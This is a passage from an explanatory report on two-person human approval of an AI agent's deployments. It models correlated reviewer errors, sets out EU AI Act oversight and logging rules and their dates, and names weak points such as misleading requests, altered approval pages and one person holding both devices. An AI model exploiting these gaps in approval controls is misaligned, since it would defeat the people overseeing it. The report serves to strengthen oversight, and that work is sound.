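| What is separate | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the people | one reviewer who is careless, under pressure or letting an agent decide | a request that misleads both |
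| the devices | the loss or compromise of one device | one person using both devices |
| the device vendors | a stolen attestation key or a flaw in one vendor's chip | both reviewers misjudging an accurate request |
| the sources of information | one altered approval page | a danger that neither source reveals |

Two people who read the same page will often make the same mistake, as Bybit's three signers did. This can happen even if they never speak to each other, because some unsafe requests are harder to recognise than others.

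Take 100 unsafe requests, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are hard to spot. Suppose that each reviewer misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the hard ones:

| Requests | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 80 obvious | 4 | 0.2 |
| 20 hard | 16 | 12.8 |
| all 100 | 20 | 13 |

Each reviewer misses 20% overall. If their mistakes were independent, only 4 of the 100 requests would get past both reviewers, but here 13 do. A third reviewer with the same abilities would only reduce that to about 10.

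Giving the second reviewer better information would help more than adding a third reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer sees a separate analysis of where the build's data came from and therefore misses only 30% of the hard requests. About 5 requests would then get past both reviewers. These rates are illustrative, but they support giving the second reviewer different evidence and hiding the first reviewer's answer until both have decided.

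Adding a second reviewer also blocks more safe requests. If each reviewer independently refused 14% of them, the pair would block 26%.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas where such systems appear. The rules could apply if build 4f2a belonged to a hiring system, for example, but an agent that deploys ordinary software is not high-risk merely because its owner requires approvals.

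Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

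The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Companies must keep the logs they control for a period of at least six months that suits the system's purpose, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* page, though other laws may change that period. A company should base the period on how long someone might dispute a decision, because if it deleted its logs after six months, it would have nothing to show an auditor a year later.

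#### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as recognising people from camera images at a distance. A company may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

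The system's logs must identify the people who verified the result, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, which uses the 2024 text. The two verifiers may come from one or more organisations and may include the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Act doesn't require them to use separate devices or vendors.

#### When the rules apply

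None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and set these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| high-risk AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

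#### Whether the Act requires cryptographic evidence

The Act's rules on oversight and logging don't require digital signatures, hardware attestation or any other cryptographic proof of approval. A database entry naming two people could meet the requirement to identify them, even though an administrator might be able to change it. Technical standards could add detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

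Signed records would still help a company defend itself if someone disputed who had approved a decision. Breckenridge and colleagues argue that approvals people cannot delegate to software provide accountability, which could help enforce human oversight policies.

Such records cover only part of what a regulator might want to see. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article written before the postponement and published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the reviewer's name and authority, what should prompt them to intervene, whom they should alert and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An approval record supplies the name and the decision, so the company has to document the rest.

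*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways for regulators to test oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective it is. A valid signature can satisfy a checklist item on whether someone approved build 4f2a, but the company would have to test the reviewers to find out whether they catch dangerous builds.
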